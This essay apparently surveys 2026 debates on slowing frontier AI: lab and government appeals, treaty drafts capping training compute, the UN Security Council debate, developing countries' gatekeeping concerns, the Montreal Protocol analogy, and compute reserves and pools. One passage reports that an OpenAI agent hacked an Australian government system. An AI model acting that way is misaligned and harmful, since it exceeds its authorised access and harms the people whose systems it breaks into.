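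Schaefer expects China to require more testing before Chinese companies release models. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cites media reports that China may restrict access to its open models, though she cannot tell whether the reason would be safety or protecting its technology. If China did restrict access, WAICO's members would lose the main thing it now gives away and would have to decide whether to object to Beijing as some of them have objected to Washington.

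## Proposals to slow frontier AI and the charge of gatekeeping

The UN's proposed fund and China's new organisation both aim to spread AI more widely. But in the second half of 2026, many people who build frontier models asked for a way to slow the most advanced work. Countries without such models had to work out whether a slowdown would protect them or keep them behind.

### Appeals that bind nobody

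On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

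They wanted such tools because no company dares to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a company that pauses while its rivals continue falls behind, so each keeps going even if all would prefer to pause. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the statement, also reached a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

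In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower improvement now so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

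Governments made their own appeal on 21 September, at the initiative of Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold.

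The appeal contains no limit on training. It promises latecomers access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region, which would help them judge other people's models but would not give them chips. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed at the launch, but no government in South Asia or Latin America did. A day later, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute.

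Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that governments, researchers and several large AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to warn one another of serious incidents. This went a little further than the September appeal because companies took part, but it is still a pledge. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) describes a campaign that asked governments to agree on firm limits by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left they had not done so.

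### Treaty drafts that cap training

Researchers and campaigners wrote the drafts that would bind governments. Most of these drafts limit the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which inspectors can check by counting chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Training above a strict threshold would be illegal, and training above a lower one would need a licence or monitoring.

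The strictest figures match those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full treaty text. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. The other three proposals come from Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre, and Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI. With an equal share of the UN's proposed $3 billion fund, a country could buy 960 H100s. To show what the caps would mean for a poor country, the table gives the time those chips would need to reach each cap at 40% of top speed.

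| Proposal | Training banned above | Time for 960 H100s to reach the ban | Licence or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | 10²⁴ operations | 1 month | 10²² operations, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10 months | no figure |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ | 83 years | 10²⁵, or about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 83 years | 10²⁵, or about 1,000 H100s |

Miotti and Aguirre would also limit the speed of a single cluster, to roughly that of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively.

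*An International Agreement* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China enforce the ban. The agreement would also ban post-training (further training of a finished model) that uses more than 10²³ operations. Members would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s to a declared site, where inspectors could check how the owner used it. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory onwards and could demand to see undeclared sites. The draft bans some research too, because developers could get around the cap with methods that reach the same capability using less compute.

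The ban would have covered models that were already behind the frontier in August 2025. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for the model underlying R1 would have reached the ban's threshold in about two weeks. The monitoring threshold of 16 H100s, which cost about $544,000 at the 2022 price, is low enough to cover many universities.

The drafters concede that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, impose losses on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They think the risk of racing towards superintelligence is worse.

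### The Security Council debate

France convened a meeting on AI on 23 September, when it held the presidency of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Amodei, another invited speaker, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to verify one another's commitments.

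The United States rejected a pause. Its representative, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" and rejected any new structure of global governance (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He had also "totally" rejected global governance of AI in February (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Instead, he offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. In June another American official, Jacob Helberg, had recommended partnerships among free-market economies over global rules (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Few governments support the American position. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's view.

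China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony", as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as open to international oversight within the UN. China gives up little by taking this position, since it would probably gain from a pause in American training and the open-weight models Fu recommended to other countries are mostly Chinese. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

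Pakistan made the most careful case for the latecomers. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the risks seriously and said people must be able to limit the speed and nature of future AI capabilities, but he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held back the rest. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he wanted these decisions made in UN forums open to every state. He also mentioned that Pakistan was a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation WAICO.

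In *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objects to a different kind of exclusion. She says developing countries should not simply receive standards that they had little part in writing. Her objection would apply equally to treaties with generous or harsh terms.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements that other latecomers made in the General Assembly the same week. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, rejected an approach that puts risk first: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance. Türkiye's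 president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI. India insisted on each nation's right to develop its own models.

Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the Assembly's debate, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from 5 four years earlier. In their statements, the latecomers took no common position on slowing AI. They came closest to agreeing that they should have a say in the rules.

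### Whom a cap would hold back

Dar's warning applies well to a low cap. Suppose an American company has trained a model with 10²⁷ operations before a treaty bans anything above 10²⁴. Unless the treaty forces the company to delete the model, it keeps a product that took a thousand times more compute than the treaty allows. It also keeps the engineers who made it and the chips to run it. A country that had trained nothing by then would be permanently behind, and inspectors would enforce the cap that kept it there.

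With a cap at 10²⁷, the same company would have to stop, while a country that had reached 10²⁴ could still increase its training a thousandfold. The best reply to the charge of gatekeeping is that a high cap stops only the leaders, so any latecomer that can afford to continue can narrow the gap. No poor country can afford to come near 10²⁷ soon, so the cap itself would not be the obstacle for most of them.

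The rules around a cap may matter more to latecomers than the cap. Because training methods improve, a developer who starts late can often match an older model with much less compute. A ban on research into such methods would take away the way of catching up that needs the least compute. Limits on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, could do the same. Willison notes that Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, though the company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A company may have sound security reasons for both requests, but a government such as Pakistan's could still reasonably see them as one policy.

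Latecomers could instead ask for an exception that let them train above the cap. If the danger lies in what a single model can do, a model trained in Lagos under an exception is as dangerous as one trained in California. Companies would also seek out exempt countries, much as E-Space went to Rwanda to file for satellites. But a latecomer could answer that it only wants to repeat what others did years earlier. A second model of a known kind creates no new ability, but it does add another holder who might misuse the model or lose it to thieves. A sensible exception would therefore cover only models whose abilities testers already understand, under the same security rules as everyone else's.

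Without a cap, latecomers are exposed to accidents they had no part in. The July break-ins hit companies that had not agreed to any test. In September Australia said it had learned only months afterwards that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government system, The News International reported. Many latecomers have less skilled security agencies than Australia and would have noticed less.

Nigeria's side replies that delay also harms people. Where doctors and teachers are scarce, slower progress in AI for health and education may do more harm than it would in a rich country, and that harm is easier to foresee than a catastrophe. This is a strong argument against broad restrictions on AI but a weaker one against limits on frontier training alone, since a clinic could keep using every existing model. Milei's objection, that state control over AI lets some people limit what everyone else can create,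 would apply even to these narrower limits.

After the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, American officials cannot claim that access would be open without global rules. Without a treaty, Washington and Beijing would probably control latecomers' access.

Critics other than latecomers also ask who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. "Pacing the Frontier" addressed its request to the US government, which is hardly neutral either. Tying duties to size instead of nationality could reduce the suspicion. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) proposes separate layers for national control, access and extreme risks, and cites the framework for systemically important banks. Regulators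 require extra capital from about thirty of the world's largest banks, wherever they are based, but not from small ones. A high training threshold would work similarly.

### The Montreal Protocol

Poor countries once accepted strict limits on a technology that rich countries had already used for decades. In the 1980s, refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

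Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year got ten extra years to comply, and could increase their use up to that level in the meantime. Americans used about four times that amount. The allowance was large enough to cancel out the treaty's cuts. China and India together had about two billion people, so at 0.3 kg each they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year. The whole world used about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986, and halving the rich countries' share would have saved less than 500,000 tonnes.

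China and India stayed out at first, which was even worse for the ozone layer because nothing limited them. They wanted money and technology. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use altogether and set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Donors offered $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund later paid China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories.

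Developing countries have half of the 14 seats on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of each half. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Every UN member has now joined. Rich countries stopped using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries by 2010. Since 1991, donors have agreed budgets totaling a little over $5 billion, about two days of capital spending on AI at the 2026 rate.

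The CFC case shows that latecomers will accept a limit when rich countries cut first and pay part of the cost. AI differs in several ways that make this bargain harder to copy. CFCs had substitutes, so a family in Delhi lost nothing by buying a fridge with a new coolant. The abilities of a frontier model have no substitute, because the abilities people want are the same ones regulators fear.

Damage to the ozone layer also depended on the total amount released, so small users did little harm and giving them a grace period was fairly safe. If one very capable model could do great harm by itself, giving small users ten extra years would be no safer than giving large users the same. A grace period might still work for models well below the frontier, where the danger grows with the number of users.

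Inspectors would also have no equivalent of the air measurements that help enforce the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists used such measurements to discover that someone was producing a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Training a model leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would have to rely on counting chips, watching electricity use and visiting sites, each of which needs either a government's cooperation or good intelligence.

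The largest difference may be political. The United States pushed for the ozone treaty, and its largest CFC producer, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. In 2026 the United States has most of the compute and opposes any AI treaty, and its president has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". If the US government changed its position, it would have better means of enforcement than the ozone negotiators had. Many countries could make CFCs, but nearly all advanced chips are made by TSMC, which already follows American export rules.

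### Benefits in exchange for restraint

Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a ban serves everyone, since no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity, and that countries should therefore need nothing in return for restraint. The argument works for governments that share Miotti's view of the danger. Nigeria's statement suggests that some do not, and they would want something in return.

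The American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed such an exchange in 2024 under the name Chips for Peace, after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely and prevent non-members from undercutting the arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange, and the dispute over its Article IV gives latecomers a reason to have the promised benefits defined in advance.

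The lower the ban's threshold, the harder it is for the holders to share compute. Under a ban at 10²⁷ operations, they could give 960 H100s to each of the 92 poorest and most vulnerable countries with little danger, since no single recipient could reach the threshold for decades. Under a ban at 10²⁴, every recipient could break the treaty within about a month, so each gift would need permanent inspectors. Donors would probably offer access to finished models instead.

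Most latecomers also have little restraint to sell. A training run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 700 million chip-hours at 40% of top speed. At 97 cents an hour for the chips alone, it would cost about $680 million before electricity, buildings and staff. A country that could never afford this gives up nothing by promising not to do it, so a hard-headed donor would pay it nothing. India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia could plausibly afford it, so a market for restraint would mainly benefit the richer latecomers. The ozone fund had the same bias, because its money went to the countries that used the most CFCs.

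Poorer countries have other things to offer. A cap fails if some government hosts an undeclared cluster, so each country that signs leaves one fewer place to hide one, although few small grids could hide the load of a very large cluster. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals at the General Assembly. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but batteries use far more of it than chips do, so its cobalt gives it more influence over carmakers than over AI companies.

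A donor may also stop delivering. Under the ozone treaty, a developing country that cannot meet its limits because the promised money or technology has not arrived can notify the other members, who may not start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter. An AI treaty could go further and suspend a country's limits if its access to models were cut off, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. That would give latecomers a guarantee, but a dispute over payment could then suspend a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, so the holders would probably refuse it.

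## Would orbit and spectrum rules work for AI compute?

Latecomers could seek compute through an AI treaty, much as they sought places in orbit through the ITU. The treaty could copy several rules used for orbits and frequencies: shares reserved in advance, first-come rights that lapse after a deadline, and limits on renting out a claim. Poor countries could also share computers, as they have shared satellites. None of these approaches would work for compute quite as it did in orbit, because chips are very different from orbital slots.

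### How chips differ from slots

Delegates reserved positions on the geostationary ring in 1988 without taking anything that anyone had paid for, because nobody made or owns the ring. Chips belong to the companies that bought them, so reserving them for latecomers requires someone to pay for them or a government to make the owners give them up.

A position in orbit is as good now as it was in 1988. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though experts disagree about how many. Even if chips never wore out, the last two years' shipments would make up most of the world's stock. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so chips that made up 10% of the world's compute at the start of the year made up only about 3% at the end. A reserve of compute therefore needs a steady supply of new chips.

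Growth in the supply of compute also helps latecomers. Brazil fears that others will fill low orbit before it is ready, but nobody can use up compute in this way. A country that buys nothing this year can buy better chips in three years for the same money, though it may never make up for the experience and customers that others gained in the meantime.

Chips are also easier to divide than orbital slots. Each slot is allotted whole, so Tuvalu received the same 800 MHz as India, but governments could share out chips by population, by need or in any other proportion.

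### What would take the place of interference

Governments respect the ITU's register largely because interference harms their own stations. The victim of a violation usually notices quickly and can retaliate. Even a small state can do this, as Tonga showed when it threatened to jam Indonesia's satellite links.

A data centre in Nairobi does not slow down one in Virginia, and an undeclared cluster does not disrupt anyone else's computing. An accident with a dangerous model could harm other countries, but the harm is uncertain and may not fall on the country that broke the rules. A government that trusts its own developers would not see that risk as a reason to obey the rules.

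The best substitute for interference as a means of enforcement is probably the need for replacement chips. Owners have to buy new ones within several years, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. Supplier governments could refuse chips to anyone who broke the rules. Unlike with interference, only one side can make this threat. Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold from Virginia, so a compute register enforced through supply would bind buyers but not suppliers, unless suppliers also bound themselves by treaty.

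A register also needs someone with authority over it. *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (2026), a proposal for sharing spectrum by software, warns that a shared record does not create legal authority by itself. Governments would still have to decide who may change an entry and how to reconcile conflicting national rules.

The ITU's existing rules directly affect compute only when the computers are in orbit, and even then only slightly. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) points out that spectrum licences depend on orbital position and transmission details, not on where the computing happens. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's estimate that launching a million tons of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of AI capacity annually. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 70 million H100s a year.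 The ITU could process the filings for all those satellites without recording any of the chips on board.

### A reserved share of one tenth

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by the end of 2025 and assumes that all of it was running by the end of March 2026. A tenth of that, 2.02 million, would give each of 130 developing countries about 15,500 if divided equally.

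The total is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, depending on how long installation takes. Each share would then be 9,200 to 12,300 H100-equivalents. The world's stock of AI compute has probably about doubled since March, and frontier training has grown too.

When a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 700,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI estimated its capital cost at $35 billion and its power capacity at 1.1 gigawatts. That is about $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent.

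The training comparison is with Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's company xAI. Training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any known run on Epoch AI's list. As before, the chips are assumed to reach 40% of top speed.

The compute needed to serve a population is harder to estimate. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and split its compute that year about equally between research and running models for customers. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) cites 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. Dividing those users by half of the December compute gives about 800 weekly users per H100-equivalent. ChatGPT probably had more users by December, which would raise the figure. But the estimate leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, and people who hand long tasks to AI agents need much more compute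 than people who ask occasional questions.

| | H100-equivalents | Cost to build | Power | Time to match Grok 4's training | Weekly users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 15,500 | $780 million | 24 MW | 2.6 years | 12 million |
| West African pool (12 countries) | 186,000 | $9.3 billion | 290 MW | 11 weeks | 150 million |
| African pool (54 countries) | 839,000 | $42 billion | 1.3 GW | 17 days | 670 million |
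| Whole reserve | 2,020,000 | $101 billion | 3.2 GW | 7 days | 1.6 billion |

One country's share is too small for frontier training. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, frontier models would use about 65 times as much compute by the time the country finished its training run.

The share could still train a fairly capable model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, took 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A country with the engineers and the data could do that much training on its share in about nine weeks.

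The share is enough to run existing models for everyone in a small country such as Togo, but for fewer than one in a hundred people in India. Only 27% of people in low-income countries are online, according to Okolo and Raji, so a share could serve all the internet users in a low-income country of about 46 million people. If governments divided the reserve by population instead, India would get over 400,000 chips and Tuvalu three.

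Pooling chips changes the result. The 12 members of the West African group ECOWAS could match Grok 4's training compute in 11 weeks if they linked all their chips. Epoch AI ranks the New Carlisle data center third in the world by compute, at 818,000 H100-equivalents, and a pool of all 54 African states would be slightly larger than New Carlisle is today. But the pool would need 1.3 gigawatts, more than the peak electricity demand of most African countries.

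A reserve of installed chips would need the consent of their owners, especially the five American companies that hold 71% of the world's compute. Reserving a tenth of the world total would take the equivalent of about a seventh of what they own. Reserving a tenth of each year's new chips would be easier. The governments that control the supply chain could require manufacturers to do this, but the United States, which would have to lead, opposes any global governance of AI.

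Cost is an even bigger obstacle. Companies spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI, so keeping the reserve at 10% would cost about $100 billion a year, more than thirty times the upper figure for the UN's proposed fund. If latecomers paid for their own chips, the reserve would only guarantee them a place in the queue. That would still help when suppliers are sold out, as they were in early 2026, when the rental price of AI chips rose about 30%.

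An unused share of AI compute would waste more money than an unused place in orbit. About 165 of the 175 states with a reserved place in orbit left it unused for decades, at little cost to anyone. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 at $25,000, so the chips in one share would cost about $390 million, or some $270,000 a day over four years, whether or not anyone used them.

Donors to a reserve could insist on a declared site and regular visits, as nuclear suppliers do, but inspectors could have 130 sites to visit, many in countries with few people qualified to guard them. A share could exceed the strictest proposed training cap, 10²⁴ operations, in under two days. Linked as a single cluster, it would also be faster than Miotti's treaty proposal allows.

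Physical limits on the links between chips could reduce this conflict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists them as a way to enforce caps. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, but eight chips in one server can run a trillion-parameter model. A country could receive its share as about 1,900 separate servers, each running its own copy. These would serve the population well but would be very slow at training a model together.

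The limit on Nvidia's H800 did not stop DeepSeek, so this limit would have to be much tighter. Better methods of training across distant sites would gradually weaken it. Latecomers that want to build their own models could also fairly call a share with this limit second-class.

### First come, first served with deadlines

A government could file a plan for a data centre and receive a place in the queue for chips or export licences. If it did not build in time, it would lose its place. The holders would give up almost nothing under this rule, and the United States could introduce it for its own licences without a treaty. A worldwide register would need the agreement of every government that controls part of the chip supply.

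The hard part would be setting the deadline. The ITU gives a constellation seven years to get its first satellite into orbit. If new AI capacity kept doubling every nine months, which is very unlikely, it would grow about 640-fold in that time. Companies need much less time to build AI capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that developers go from empty land to a working site in under two years. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, took about three months to install delivered chips in early 2025, and weeks by the end of that year.

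A two-year deadline would suit these companies, but a country that has to build a power station first would miss it. A deadline long enough for that country could let speculators hold places in the queue for years with data centres that exist only on paper. The ITU has never fully resolved this trade-off, and fast-changing chips make it worse.

First come, first served would also favour whoever has money now. G42 owns a site at the Abu Dhabi campus planned with the United States, and Epoch AI expects that site to hold about 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. That is as much as the whole reserve for 130 countries, and the site's claim would rank ahead of the claim of any country that filed later.

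The filings would help inspectors a lot, because they would state the location, size and owner of each planned site. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists an international chip registry as one way to make computing power more visible to governments. But a use-it-or-lose-it rule rewards building quickly, which a treaty to slow AI would be meant to discourage. If governments limited the world's total number of chips and honoured existing claims first, the United States could keep most of the compute indefinitely.

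### Limits on resale

A country that could not use its share could rent it out, as Tonga rented its orbital slots. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its compute grew that year from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI used about a million on average, it paid about $15,000 a year for each. At that price, one share would bring in about $240 million a year before electricity and staff costs. That is roughly four times Tuvalu's GDP.

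With that income available, most small countries would do better to rent out their chips than to use them. Many of the chips would sit idle if the rules forbade this. Allowing it would return most of the compute to the companies that already lead and turn the reserve into a cash payment. A poor country might reasonably prefer the cash if it reached the treasury. Most of Tonga's income from orbital slots did not reach its treasury, so any rule that allows resale should require governments to publish the price and the recipient.

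Resale also makes it harder to know who is using the chips. The US limits remote access for customers from embargoed countries to the equivalent of 760 H100s, about 5% of one share. A supplier government can impose such limits alone, with little burden on itself. They help inspectors because chips stay where their owners declared them.

Another possibility is to trade training permits instead of chips. Chen and colleagues describe proposals for cap-and-trade in arithmetic operations, modelled on pollution permits, and call for pilot projects to test them. An authority would set a yearly limit on the operations used for training and give each country permits, which companies would have to buy to train large models. Latecomers would earn money by selling permits, without having to build or guard anything. The plan would need the agreement of the countries where large training runs happen, chiefly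 the United States and China.

Cap-and-trade suits carbon dioxide because, as with CFCs, the harm depends on total emissions. With frontier AI, one very large training run may be more dangerous than a hundred small ones. Suppose 130 countries each received permits for 10²⁶ operations. A single company could buy them all and train a model with 26 times the compute of Grok 4. Permits would therefore work as a safety measure only alongside a limit on the compute used in each run.

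Chen and colleagues also discuss licences for any training run above about 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A licensing office could review 30 models carefully, but by 2030 it would need many more staff or a higher threshold. The same pressure led to repeated increases in the computer export limits of the 1990s.

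### Supervised access to pooled machines

Under this arrangement, a group of countries would own a few large data centres together. Users would send their work over a network, and the operator would record who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. Remote use need not be inferior. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use chips rented from cloud companies. They can rely on rented chips because they have large contracts and several suppliers. Shared ownership could give a pool's members similar security.

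*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats the now common division of countries into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful AI compute. A pool would probably help Compute Desert countries most, because none of them would need enough demand to fill a data centre by itself.

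Members would need a way to divide the computing time. Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop worked on this problem in *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026), for a small quantum computer at SURF, the Dutch computing cooperative for research and education. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Laws and contracts, including export controls, settle some of the claims. Where these leave a choice, the host has to decide which values count and consult the people affected.

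SURF's national supercomputer, Snellius, gives out time through research grants, contracts with institutions, European programmes and co-investment. A country with few established researchers and little money would get almost nothing this way, even if every decision were fair. A pool for latecomers would also need a guaranteed minimum. If the West African pool divided half its chips equally and awarded the rest on merit, each member would be sure of about 7,800 chips.

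Lane and colleagues leave the final decision to the host, which is reasonable for a national research centre. In a pool owned by several states, the same rule would give the host country control over everyone else's access, so members would have to share that power.

A pool would need fewer parties to agree than a worldwide reserve, because only its members, the host country and the United States, as licensor of the chips, would have to consent. The pool could start with a few thousand chips and add more as demand grew, and a supplier could sell to it without giving up control over where the chips went.

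Pools are also the easiest of these arrangements to inspect, because ten regional pools would mean ten or twenty sites instead of 130. A pool's operator could stop a forbidden training run before it started, whereas an inspector might find out months later. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests multiparty control, in which several parties must each approve a risky run. This would matter in a large pool such as the West African one, which could do 10²⁵ operations in a day and a half.

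The operator would find it harder to tell what a job is for. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a system in which the shares of compute for different purposes change when AI reaches a milestone that outsiders can observe. A pool could adopt this idea by letting members train models freely until tests found dangerous hacking ability, then moving most chips to running existing models. But according to the paper, enforcement depends on a meaningful distinction between running models, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Some correctly labelled safety work also makes models more capable. The size and length of a job are easier to measure, so a cap on operations is the more practical rule. Users could still split a large run into small jobs, so the operator would have to add up each customer's total and know who its customers are.

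Pools have two drawbacks. A host government could seize the machines, and the United States could refuse replacements, so members would want sites in several countries. Pooling also creates clusters capable of frontier training where none existed. The West African pool would exceed the single-cluster limits that both Miotti and Aguirre propose, so its members would have to split its chips into unconnected clusters, at least two to meet Aguirre's limit and about nineteen to meet Miotti's.

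### Dangerous capability and other suppliers

Critics of a generous share can argue, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did to justify the Diffusion Rule, that it would spread dangerous capabilities. The strength of this objection depends on which models are dangerous. If only models at the frontier are, a single country's share is nearly harmless. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, more countries will reach that level each year with the same chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In that case, withholding chips would only delay the spread, though the delay could give defenders time to prepare.

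A pool with a cap, or a share made up of unlinked servers, addresses much of this concern about new models. Neither does much to prevent misuse of existing open-weight models, which need only a few chips.

The opposite objection is that withholding compute sends countries to suppliers who impose no conditions. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that technology controls have not effectively limited the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. Chinese institutions wrote most of the report, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, and several contributors work for Chinese companies that the controls affect.

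The evidence on hardware does not yet support them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses chips from the Chinese company Huawei, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Horinger site's capacity is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five countries' shares. China would need 26 sites of that size to match the reserve, and its own companies want every chip they can get.

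The objection is much stronger for models, because a country without access to American models can download Chinese open-weight ones and run them without safeguards. It will also grow stronger for hardware if Huawei's output rises. American officials can ask for inspections in return for chips as long as buyers have no good alternative, so offering supervised compute soon would secure more safety than offering it later.
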